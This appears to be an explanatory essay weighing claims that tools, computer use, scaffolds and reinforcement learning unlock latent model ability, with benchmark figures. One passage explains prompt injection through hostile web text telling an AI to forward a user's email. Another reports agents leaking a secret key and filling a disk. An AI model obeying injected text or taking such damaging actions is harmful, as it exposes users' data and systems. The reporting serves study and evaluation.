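The size of the gain depended on the test. On trivia questions, the browser raised accuracy from 58.7% to 69.5%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a 760-million-parameter model improved more from browsing and choosing the best of several answers than from growing to 175 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain at over 220. But that figure is inflated, as Minerva's was, because larger versions of GPT-3 did not give a higher share of true and informative answers.

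The other estimate for WebGPT is about 13, because training on eight times as many demonstrations improved the model more than increasing its size from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. Every model in that comparison could use the browser, so the estimate reflects the gain from extra training, not from web access.

### From single tools to the whole screen

Aschenbrenner thought that models able to read images as well as text would soon gain the remaining tools "in one fell swoop" by using a whole computer, rather than having developers add them one by one. He expected them to need longer reasoning to make full use of the computer on long jobs.

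A computer-use agent works in a loop:

1. The model receives the task and a screenshot, or a structured list of the buttons, links and text on the page.
2. It chooses an action, such as clicking at a point, typing, pressing a key or waiting.
3. A program carries out the action and lets the screen update.
4. The model receives a new screenshot and chooses again, until it decides it has finished or runs out of steps.

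### The record on short tasks

Researchers have mostly used three tests of computer use. WebVoyager tests agents on popular live websites, mainly by having them look things up, such as a recipe or a flight. Another model usually grades the result. Because the sites are live, they can change between one test and the next. WebArena avoids such changes by using working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, and many of its tasks require changing something there. OSWorld covers a whole desktop, with 369 tasks that involve files, spreadsheets, settings and creative software. In 2025 its maintainers fixed more than 300 bugs and rereleased it as OSWorld-Verified, according to gentic.news, a site that tracks scores.

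Anthropic released its first computer-use model in October 2024. It completed about 15% of OSWorld's tasks from screenshots, or 22% when allowed more steps. OpenAI's agent followed in January 2025 and scored 87% on WebVoyager, 58% on WebArena and 38% on OSWorld. People score about 78% on WebArena and 72% on OSWorld, so only WebVoyager looked close to solved.

By 2026 the best WebVoyager score that gentic.news listed was 97.1%, by Surfer 2, an agent from H Company. Progress on OSWorld was faster.

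| System | OSWorld or OSWorld-Verified score | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first computer-use model | 15% | October 2024 |
| OpenAI's agent | 38% | January 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | Listed February 2026 |
| People | 72.4% | Measured on the original test |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | Listed May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Listed June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | August 2026 |

The scores for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 come from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, and the score for Opus 4.8 comes from a table by R&D World (2026). The last score comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), in a category for models that work only through the screen. The full leaderboard also includes agents that write code or read the page structure, and its best score is 90.2%.

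The human score came from computer science students who had not used the software before, though some trackers call it an expert baseline. It was also measured before the bug fixes. The fair conclusion is that the best models now complete short desktop tasks more often than a competent person new to the program.

### What the short tasks leave out

OSWorld tasks typically take a person about two minutes and rarely involve more than one or two programs. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators built 108 longer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, matching receipts in an inbox to charges in a bank account, and finding the employee's details in an old report. Partway through, a new email changes the claim, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played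 by another model.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on the short tasks but fully completed 20.6% of the long ones. It earned 54.8% of the available points on the long tasks, which had an average of 27 checks each. Completed tasks account for 20.6 percentage points of that, so it earned about 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed. Each attempt cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed task.

The models also did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models plotted completed any task longer than 163 minutes. The tasks only approximate professional work. About 90% came from trained annotators who had learned the software from tutorials and their own experiments, and a small share came from interviews with practitioners.

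Newer models do better. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model earned 72.6% of the points at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The times come from a simulation, and the tasks are a subset that runs without internet access. The announcement doesn't give the share of tasks completed in full.

Steel.dev lists two results that include a full-completion rate. Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the points and completed 41.7% of the tasks, but Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading. An agent from Simular, a company that helped build the benchmark, completed 28% at $15.70 per task. Full completion seems to have risen a good deal within months, though these results are not directly comparable with the earlier 20.6%.

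The strongest agents also point and click less than Aschenbrenner's picture suggests, choosing between the screen and older tools. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and direct connections to software, while Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to those methods and about 37% to the screen. GPT-5.5's approach was efficient where the software had a clear structure, but it did worse when a rule was visible only on the screen.

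### Why agents fail

Small errors add up over a long task. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task. If errors were independent, an agent that got each action right 99% of the time would complete 318 actions without a mistake only 4% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per action, it would do so 73% of the time. These figures underestimate the chance of success, because an agent can notice a mistake and undo it. But the models in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors.

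Most failures were lapses of memory or judgement rather than clicks in the wrong place. Agents forgot a condition in the instructions, missed a message that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted without checking. A better view of the screen would not fix these weaknesses, but longer reasoning and better memory are supposed to address them.

Interfaces still cause problems. Waiting made up about 14% of all actions. A page can also change between the screenshot and the click, as when a pop-up moves, and each extra turn adds another chance of this. Letting Opus 4.8 take several actions per turn cut its average number of turns from about 190 to 103 and raised full completion from 18.5% to 20.6%. Models have become better at finding the right button. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating items in detailed screenshots, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6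 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A web page can contain hostile text, such as a sentence telling any AI that reads it to forward the user's email. The model receives the user's instructions and the page through the same input, so it can mistake the page's text for instructions from the user. Nakano and colleagues considered their 2021 system low-risk because it could only search and follow existing links, but an agent with a logged-in browser can also send messages and spend money.

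Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 resist such attacks about as well as their predecessors, which suggests that protection has not improved along with capability. Short tests such as OSWorld were not designed to measure resistance to them, so a high score is not evidence that an agent is safe to leave unsupervised on the open web.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one published a project with a secret access key still in it. Another noticed that the machine had about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. On OpenAI's internal test of computer-use safety, built from tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the failure rate fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. When a separate automatic reviewer checked the actions, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%.

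### Access or training

*Toolformer* reports results with the tools switched off, which separates the effect of the training from the effect of using the tools. On arithmetic, the training alone added 7 points and using the calculator added another 26. Most of the gain came from access to the calculator, although the model needed the training to call it at all.

Models could already operate a computer through a loop of screenshots and clicks in 2024, and their success rate on short desktop tasks has since risen from about 15% to 86%. Access to a computer made this ability possible but cannot explain most of the rise. Some of the rise came from better scaffolds. gentic.news reports that Opus 4.7's score of 82.8% followed a fix to its tool for zooming in on the screen and an increase in its output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens.

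The developers point to training but do not say how much they used. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had trained its first computer-use model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that the skill carried over to other software surprisingly quickly. That fits Aschenbrenner's idea that a small change can unlock a large ability, but the model still failed most OSWorld tasks. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning for its 2025 agent, and it describes GPT-6 Astra as combining advances in computer use with "targeted training for professional environments". OpenAI does not give the amount of that training or a score for the same model without it.

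On Wizwand's list, GUI-Owl, an 8-billion-parameter model that Alibaba built for operating screens, scored 52.3%. Alibaba's general model Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, scored 38.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 8.6%, though both were among the strongest general models of their time. This suggests that training on screens matters more than size or general ability. However, the scores come from different testers, and some of the lowest may be due to scaffolds that did not suit the models.

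## Scaffolding programs and agent loops

An agent that operates a computer depends on a scaffold, a program that takes the screenshots, carries out the clicks and decides when to stop. Aschenbrenner listed scaffolding among the fixes that had already worked, citing three results. A search program had lifted GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 on short coding problems. The coding agent Devin had far outscored GPT-4 on real software bugs. GPT-4 agents had improved from 5% to nearly 40% in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In each case, part of the gain came from something other than the scaffold.

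### One cycle of the loop

On its own, a language model takes in one piece of text and returns another. Davidson and colleagues note that this works poorly for some tasks, such as those that involve trial and error or several subtasks. A scaffold addresses this by calling the model repeatedly and giving it the results of its earlier choices.

Take a bug in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library. It is one of 2,294 tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from problems that people reported in open-source projects on the website GitHub. The agent receives the bug report and a copy of the code, then works through the same cycle many times:

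1. The scaffold assembles the context, which consists of instructions, the bug report and a record of the work so far.
2. It sends this text to the model, which replies with some reasoning and a command, such as one that opens a file.
3. The scaffold runs the command on the copy of the code.
4. It adds the output, including any error message, to the record.
5. It checks whether the model has declared the job finished or used up its allowance of time or tokens.
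6. If neither has happened, the cycle starts again.

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes how Devin, the company's agent, handled this bug. Devin first inserted a line of code exactly as the bug report proposed, but the line used a variable that the program had not yet defined. Devin then ran the test code from the bug report, got errors, corrected the file and ran the test again. The test passed, and Devin stopped. A model that had to answer in one go would have submitted the faulty line.

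### A hundred lines of code or a tree search

Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes one of the smallest working scaffolds, whose core loop takes about 100 lines of code. Its only tool is a command line. The model doesn't need a special format for tool calls, because the program extracts the command from the model's reply and runs it. The model must decide for itself which files to read and whether to test its changes.

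At the other extreme is LATS, short for Language Agent Tree Search, the program behind Aschenbrenner's GPT-3.5 example. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models*, adapted a search method from game-playing programs. A simple loop follows one line of work to its end, but LATS keeps many partial attempts in a tree and goes back to the promising ones. Each round has up to six operations:

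- *Selection.* Starting from the top of the tree, the program picks the most promising branch at each level.
- *Expansion.* It asks the model for several possible next actions, usually five, and tries each one.
- *Evaluation.* The model scores each new branch for how likely it is to succeed.
- *Simulation.* The program continues the best branch until the attempt ends.
- *Backpropagation.* It updates the score of every step along that branch to reflect the result.
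- *Reflection.* After a failure, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the program includes it in later prompts.

The selection rule gives each branch the value

V/N + w√(ln P / N)

where V is the total score the branch has earned, N is the number of times the search has visited it, P is the number of visits to the step above it, and w sets how much the search favours exploring. Suppose one branch has an average score of 0.75 after four visits and another has 0.5 after one visit. With P = 5 and w = 1, their values are about 1.38 and 1.77, so the program explores the branch with the lower average because it has hardly tried it.

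LATS needs no training because one unmodified model does the acting, scoring and reflecting, but it needs many model calls. Other scaffolds from the same period also used a lot of compute. Tree of Thoughts had a model propose and rate partial solutions to number puzzles, such as making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this used more than 100 times as much compute as writing out a single solution. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, took a less compute-intensive approach. It saved the code for each skill it mastered so that it could reuse simple skills in harder ones.

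### How GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4

HumanEval, the benchmark Aschenbrenner cited, tests whether a model can write short Python functions that match a written description. For each problem, LATS first had the model write four tests. It then generated up to eight rounds of five programs, ran them on those tests, and used the share of tests passed to guide the search. At the end, it submitted the program with the highest score, and the benchmark's own tests determined whether that program was correct.

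| Model | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Chain of thought | 46.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | RAP, a similar search that doesn't run the code | 63.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Reflexion, which runs tests and reflects on failures | 68.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | LATS | 86.9% |
| GPT-4 | Single answer | 80.1% |
| GPT-4 | Reflexion | 91.0% |
| GPT-4 | LATS | 94.4% |

A later revision of the paper lowers the LATS scores to 83.8% for GPT-3.5 and 92.7% for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's statement holds with either set of scores, but the comparison was uneven because GPT-3.5 could write and test up to 40 programs, while GPT-4 gave one untested answer. Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS used about 80 times as much compute per problem as a single answer. Aschenbrenner treated test-time compute as a separate hobble that developers had yet to fix, so crediting the whole gain to scaffolding and then adding the gain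 from test-time compute would count part of it twice.

The feedback mattered at least as much as the search. On GPT-3.5, RAP, which searched in much the same way but ran no code, scored 24 points lower than LATS. On GPT-4, the simpler Reflexion gained about 11 of the 14 points that LATS added. The Python interpreter also supplied information that GPT-3.5 didn't have, so calling the whole result a hidden ability of the model would be an overstatement.

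Zhou and colleagues also tested LATS on 100 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. LATS scored 61%, while a simple agent scored 32%, or 38% with the best of 50 attempts. LATS fell to 37% when they removed the model's scoring of branches, and to 56% when they removed the written reflections. But these searches could learn whether a finished attempt was right and try again if it wasn't. Someone asking a real question doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell the agent whether to try again. METR left both LATS and Reflexion out of its own comparison because its tasks allow only one submission.

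In a simulated online shop, LATS bought an item that met every requirement 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the simple agent and about 60% for human experts. The model's reflections there were often too generic to help.

### What Devin's figures compared

*Situational Awareness* states that GPT-4 could solve only about 2% of SWE-bench, but "with Devin's agent scaffolding it jumps to 14-23%". This implies that Devin ran on GPT-4. The Decoder reported at the time that Cognition had not said which model Devin used, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from a better scaffold, a better model, or both.

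The numbers also come from three different set-ups.

| Result | Model | What the system received |
|---|---|---|
| 1.74% | GPT-4 | The bug report and exactly the files that needed editing |
| 1.96% | Claude 2 | The bug report and files chosen by an automatic search |
| 4.80% | Claude 2 | The bug report and exactly the files that needed editing |
| 13.86% | Undisclosed (Devin) | The bug report and the whole project, with up to 45 minutes to work |
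| 23% | Undisclosed (Devin) | The same, plus the tests that the fix had to pass |

The GPT-4 result comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, and covers a random quarter of the tasks. Cognition also used a random quarter, and Devin solved 79 of 570 (13.86%). The 23% comes from a separate experiment on 100 tasks, in which Devin was given the tests it had to pass. Cognition itself called this result "incomparable" with others on SWE-bench, though a programmer might well give an agent a test to pass in real work. In one of the tasks, the test required an exact error message that the bug report didn't mention, so no agent could have passed without seeing the test. The top of Aschenbrenner's range is therefore partly due to extra information, and 13.86% is the fairer figure.

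The baseline was also weak, because the plain models had to write their changes in a single attempt, in a strict format that a program could apply to the code. GPT-4 produced a usable format only 34% of the time. Some of Devin's gain came from editing files directly, and from running the code and seeing the errors. In 72% of its successes, Devin worked for more than ten minutes, which fits Cognition's view that it did well because of repeated attempts.

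A cleaner comparison came within weeks, when researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, a scaffold with commands designed to help a model browse and edit a project. The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels* reports that it solved 12.29% of SWE-bench with GPT-4. That is about seven times GPT-4's earlier score, although the plain model had been told which files to edit. OpenAI had released newer versions of GPT-4 in the meantime, so training may account for some of the difference. Even so, Aschenbrenner's general point still holds, because a model that could fix very few real bugs in one attempt could fix about one in eight with a loop and suitable tools.

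### METR's GPT-4 agents

METR's March 2024 study comes closest to testing the value of scaffolding directly, because the evaluators knew which version of GPT-4 they were running and could change the scaffold separately. They wanted to know how much more dangerous a model could become if someone kept improving it after a safety test.

METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The first had a short prompt and could run code in Python or on a command line. The second used OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls. The third added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and reading images. In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings chose among them.

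The 195 tasks fell into twelve groups. They included programming puzzles, hard science questions, repairing a misconfigured server, building a simple website and estimating quantities without internet access. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the weight. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and a higher limit would hardly have helped.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
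| GPT-4 base model, basic scaffold | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4 as released in March 2023, basic scaffold | about 20%, as Aschenbrenner reports it |
| GPT-4 as updated in June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% (±6) |
| The same June model, most elaborate scaffold | 38% (±6) |

Aschenbrenner's numbers are right, but he credited the last rise to post-training, tools and scaffolding together, and judging scaffolding requires separating them. OpenAI's post-training raised the rate by about 25 points (26 before rounding), and METR's work added 8, a gain that was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error were independent, the uncertainty on that gain would be about 8.5 points either way, so the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16.

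The study's results can be roughly converted into training compute. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate agent helped about as much as OpenAI's post-training did. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If that ratio holds here, 25 points correspond to about ten times the compute, and METR's 8 points to about a doubling. Lifland and colleagues had put the total gain from scaffolding at 44 times by October 2023. The conversion is crude because it treats all points as equal in size and METR had tuned its agents mostly for GPT-4, but the twentyfold disagreement is probably too large for these flaws to explain.

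The measured gains may be too high. METR chose tasks on which agents of about this strength would differ, and kept some groups of tasks only if an agent based on a newer GPT-4 could solve at least one. METR also spent only a day or two writing prompts for the base model, which probably made it look weaker than it was and inflated the measured value of post-training.

However, METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, which allows a limited kind of training, and it left out obvious techniques such as training the agent on human demonstrations. METR expected that plenty of room for improvement remained. It tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, others can't easily make it dramatically more capable.

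A poor scaffold could hurt performance, though. Two popular open-source agents of the time, AutoGPT and a version of the simple ReAct loop built with the LangChain software library, performed noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model. Small differences in prompts and tools were enough to cause the gap.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

METR's study covered models from 2023. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a larger controlled comparison on models from spring 2026 and published his predictions before collecting the data. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each. He planned 6,255 runs across three scaffolds and five models, and 5,907 finished.

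The scaffolds were:

- *ReAct.* The model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action.
- *Planner-Actor-Rater.* The model first writes a short plan, then carries it out with tools. In a third role, it judges the answer and either accepts it or sends the work back with a reason.
- *Planner-then-Executor.* The model writes a detailed plan without using tools, and a fresh copy then follows it.

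The same model played every role within a scaffold. The figures below give the percentage of correct answers on the harder questions. They leave out 314 runs of Anthropic's models that a software fault ended.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 |
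| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |

Switching scaffolds changed Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, more than the gap between most of these models. Opus trailed GPT-5.5 by about 21 points under ReAct but led it by about 6 under Planner-Actor-Rater. Someone who compared the two models under different scaffolds could easily attribute to the models a difference that came from the scaffolds.

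Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The Claude models fitted this prediction on the easier questions, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap, which counts against the idea that scaffolding stops mattering as models improve.

But the 28 points don't measure only the value of a better loop. Starace took the ReAct agent unchanged from a standard library, with a web browser that it had to operate step by step. The other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor instead. The two scaffolds with identical tools differed by only 1.3 points for Opus and 3.4 for Sonnet. Gemini gained 10.9 points from planning first, and GPT-5.5 gained 4.3, while Haiku lost 26.2. Much of the benefit to Opus probably came from the tools. If errors from the software fault count as wrong answers,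 the Opus gap falls from 28 points to 14.

Starace also switched off extended reasoning for every model, because its costs were hard to predict. A written plan may replace some of the planning a reasoning model would do anyway, so the gaps could be smaller with reasoning on, but nobody ran the experiment that way.

The more structured scaffolds made fewer tool calls on the harder questions. Planner-Actor-Rater averaged 8.8 per attempt and Planner-then-Executor 6.4, compared with 22 for ReAct. Part of the difference probably comes from the browser, which needs several actions to do what one search can. After an error along the way, ReAct still reached the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% and 51% for the other two. Gemini with a plan was the most accurate combination and also the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer, compared with $1.20 for Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater.

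No scaffold was best for every model. Starace predicted that planning first would help most with questions about attached files. The prediction failed, but the test included only 16 such questions.

### How well a minimal scaffold does

The results are different in programming. In 2025 the SWE-agent team tried to find the simplest program that would still perform near the best. The result, mini-SWE-agent, solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model in its own unpublished scaffold. SWE-bench describes Verified as a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. By late 2025 mini-SWE-agent had reached 74% with Gemini 3 Pro, according to SWE-agent.

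These scores aren't directly comparable to the 12.29% that the original SWE-agent achieved with GPT-4, because the earlier test included unclear or impossible tasks. Still, a 2025 model with a command line did very well on the kind of work that GPT-4 mostly failed at in 2024, even though GPT-4 had a purpose-built set of commands. The SWE-agent team's explanation is that developers used to train models mainly to chat, so scaffolds needed elaborate machinery to compensate, whereas developers now train models to act as coding agents. The SWE-bench maintainers use mini-SWE-agent for a separate ranking of models, in which every model gets what they call "just a simple ReAct agent loop".

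Commercial scaffolds have also shown little clear advantage in tests. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial coding agents, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It measured the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Neither commercial agent outperformed METR's two scaffolds. One is a plain ReAct loop, and the other, Triframe, asks for strategic advice before every action. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post about the limits of METR's tests, calls the result "really surprising" and doesn't settle on an explanation.

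METR's finding shows that different good scaffolds perform about equally well on these tasks. It doesn't show that the scaffold makes no difference, because METR had put effort into its own. Starace reports that METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study. Claude Code and Codex are also products for programmers who watch, interrupt and correct them, whereas METR's tests leave the agent to work alone, so features that help a person follow the work wouldn't raise a score there.

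The SWE-agent project also says mini-SWE-agent beats both commercial tools on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark. The project has an obvious interest in this finding, but the result is consistent with METR's.

### Absorbed by training, or still unclaimed?

One reading of this record is that scaffolding gains are temporary. Engineers discover that a model does better if it plans, tests its work and corrects mistakes. Developers then train those behaviors into the next model, which no longer needs the scaffold. Results on SWE-bench Verified fit this account well. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little work on elicitation and 62.2% with a lot, a gap of 29 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap between the 100-line program and Anthropic's scaffold was 5 points.

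The newer model gained less from scaffolding, only partly because high scores leave less room to improve. Scaffolding raised the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) 3.3-fold for the older model and 1.3-fold for the newer one. The size of the decline is uncertain because the two comparisons used different simple set-ups as baselines and Anthropic's scaffold may not have been the best possible.

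The opposing view is that today's models can do much more than anyone has got out of them, which its supporters call an overhang. They point out that people discovered most of what GPT-3 could do only after its release. They argue that improvements in prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding will keep turning up because AI companies put far more effort into building the next model than into studying the current one. Supporters consider it weak evidence against an overhang that nobody can name the missing abilities today, since nobody could have named today's techniques three years ago.

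Critics of this view ask for an example of a useful task that current models fail but could do with a better general scaffold. In their experience, models fail on unfamiliar code because of shallow reasoning, which a scaffold can do little to fix. They also distinguish general improvements from long prompts tailored to one job, where some of the skill belongs to the person who worked out the method and wrote it down. Extra compute may help, but one estimate in the debate is that it would only provide, at a much higher cost, abilities that would arrive 6 to 12 months later anyway.

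One critic usefully suggested asking whether the best model from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people tried hard enough to elicit its abilities. The SWE-bench figures give a partial answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.2% with extensive elicitation, and its successor Sonnet 4 scored 65% in a bare loop. On this benchmark, elicitation was therefore worth almost one model generation. That is a large gain, though people who waited for the next model got the same result without the work. METR's 2024 results are similar, with OpenAI's post-training between March and June 2023 adding about 10 points and METR's own scaffolding adding 8.

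Both sides could be right about different kinds of work. Developers have trained models intensively on programming, where a test can check the answer and customers pay well. They have probably trained them much less on jobs with vague goals. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, and the model made many poor decisions. Anthropic thought more careful prompts and easier business tools would fix many of the mistakes, but it also mentioned additional training. Starace's results on GAIA also suggest that the choice of tools still matters on general questions, though they may overstate how much because reasoning was switched off.

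Some people think evaluators can use a model's scores on well-trained tasks to estimate an upper bound on the overhang. If a model can do a programming job of a certain difficulty after heavy training, a cautious evaluator could assume that better elicitation would let it do equally hard work in other fields, and plan for that. Others reply that nobody knows how to compare the difficulty of a programming job with that of running a shop, and that evaluators can't estimate an upper bound for abilities nobody has thought to test.

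## Whether the ability was already in the model

The dispute over an overhang is partly about Claim 2, that the ability was already in the model and took little compute to unlock. The rival view is that new training created the ability. The two views lead to different predictions about how much compute a fix takes, how widely its benefits spread and how older models respond to it.

If the ability was already in the model, a fix that takes little compute should also help with tasks that the training never covered. An older model should also improve with a method invented after its pre-training. If new training created the ability, bigger gains should take more compute, and the model should improve mainly on the tasks it was trained on. An older model would need the full course of training to improve much.

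Chain-of-thought prompting clearly fits the view that the ability was already in the model. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the kind of training used for o1 and later reasoning models, is harder to classify.

### Learning from checkable answers

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published a detailed account of this training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a model called R1-Zero, which they trained directly from a base model without any fine-tuning in between. Each training step went as follows:

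1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in maths, programming or logic.
2. A program checked every answer and gave it a reward for being correct, plus one for setting out the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
3. The program scored each answer against the other answers to the same question: (its reward − the average reward) / (the standard deviation of the rewards).
4. The training adjusted the weights to make answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely, with a limit on how far the model could change at once.

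Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 get the same format reward. Counting only correctness, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Nobody showed R1-Zero a worked solution. Over 10,400 steps, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem. The 2025 audit of Aschenbrenner's forecasts used 71.0%, a figure that the current version of the paper no longer gives. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often. Guo and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute unlock it.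 Apart from the condition about compute, this conclusion is very close to Claim 2.

The starting score of 15.6% makes the jump look larger than it was. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2%, so conventional post-training could account for about 24 of the 62 points. DeepSeek also pre-trained the base model on text from up to July 2024, including web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. Some of the reasoning ability that looks latent in the base model may therefore come from OpenAI's post-training.

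### More attempts for the base model

A low score does not prove that a base model lacks an ability, because the model may find the right answer only occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was right, a measure called pass@*k*.

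Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and the trained version solves it in 50%. With one attempt, the trained model is 50 times as likely to succeed. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^256), and the trained model is almost certain to have one. Checking whether any of 256 attempts succeeds therefore comes closer to measuring what a model can do at all than scoring a single attempt, which measures how reliable it is.

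The table gives results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 821 competition-style maths problems that it had not practised.

| Reinforcement learning steps | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved within 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training more than doubled the model's score on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in maths, programming and questions about images, with language models of up to 32 billion parameters. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 with repeated attempts. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

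Fine-tuning on a stronger model's output, by contrast, adds abilities that the base model lacked. A small model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its own base model however many attempts each was given. This kind of fine-tuning therefore doesn't fit Claim 2, even though the survey by Davidson and colleagues counted it among the cheap enhancements.

### Lucky answers

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@*k* counts lucky guesses as successes. On the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once. Wen and colleagues had another model read the reasoning, and they counted a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On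 that measure, a model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

A reward for the final answer can also improve the reasoning, because sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Sound reasoning therefore earns a higher score on average, and training makes it more common.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models could solve. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Wen and colleagues' result depends on how well their judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, recognises sound reasoning, although they checked a sample by hand. Both results can be true,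 because a base model may be able to write a sound solution but rarely do so, and training may make that solution common.

### What the training changes

Later experiments mostly support Yue and colleagues for small models and short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small maths model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting, and finds that longer training adds a modest improvement in reasoning.

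*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the places where training changes an answer by running a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the text, except that the trained model chose the word wherever the two models' most likely next words differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, a rise from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

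Each borrowed word changes everything the base model writes next, so the fix is larger than it looks. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing the borrowed words with simple rules, such as inserting "Wait" at fixed points, but did not get the same benefit. The base model could carry out the better solutions but could not identify when to change course on its own.

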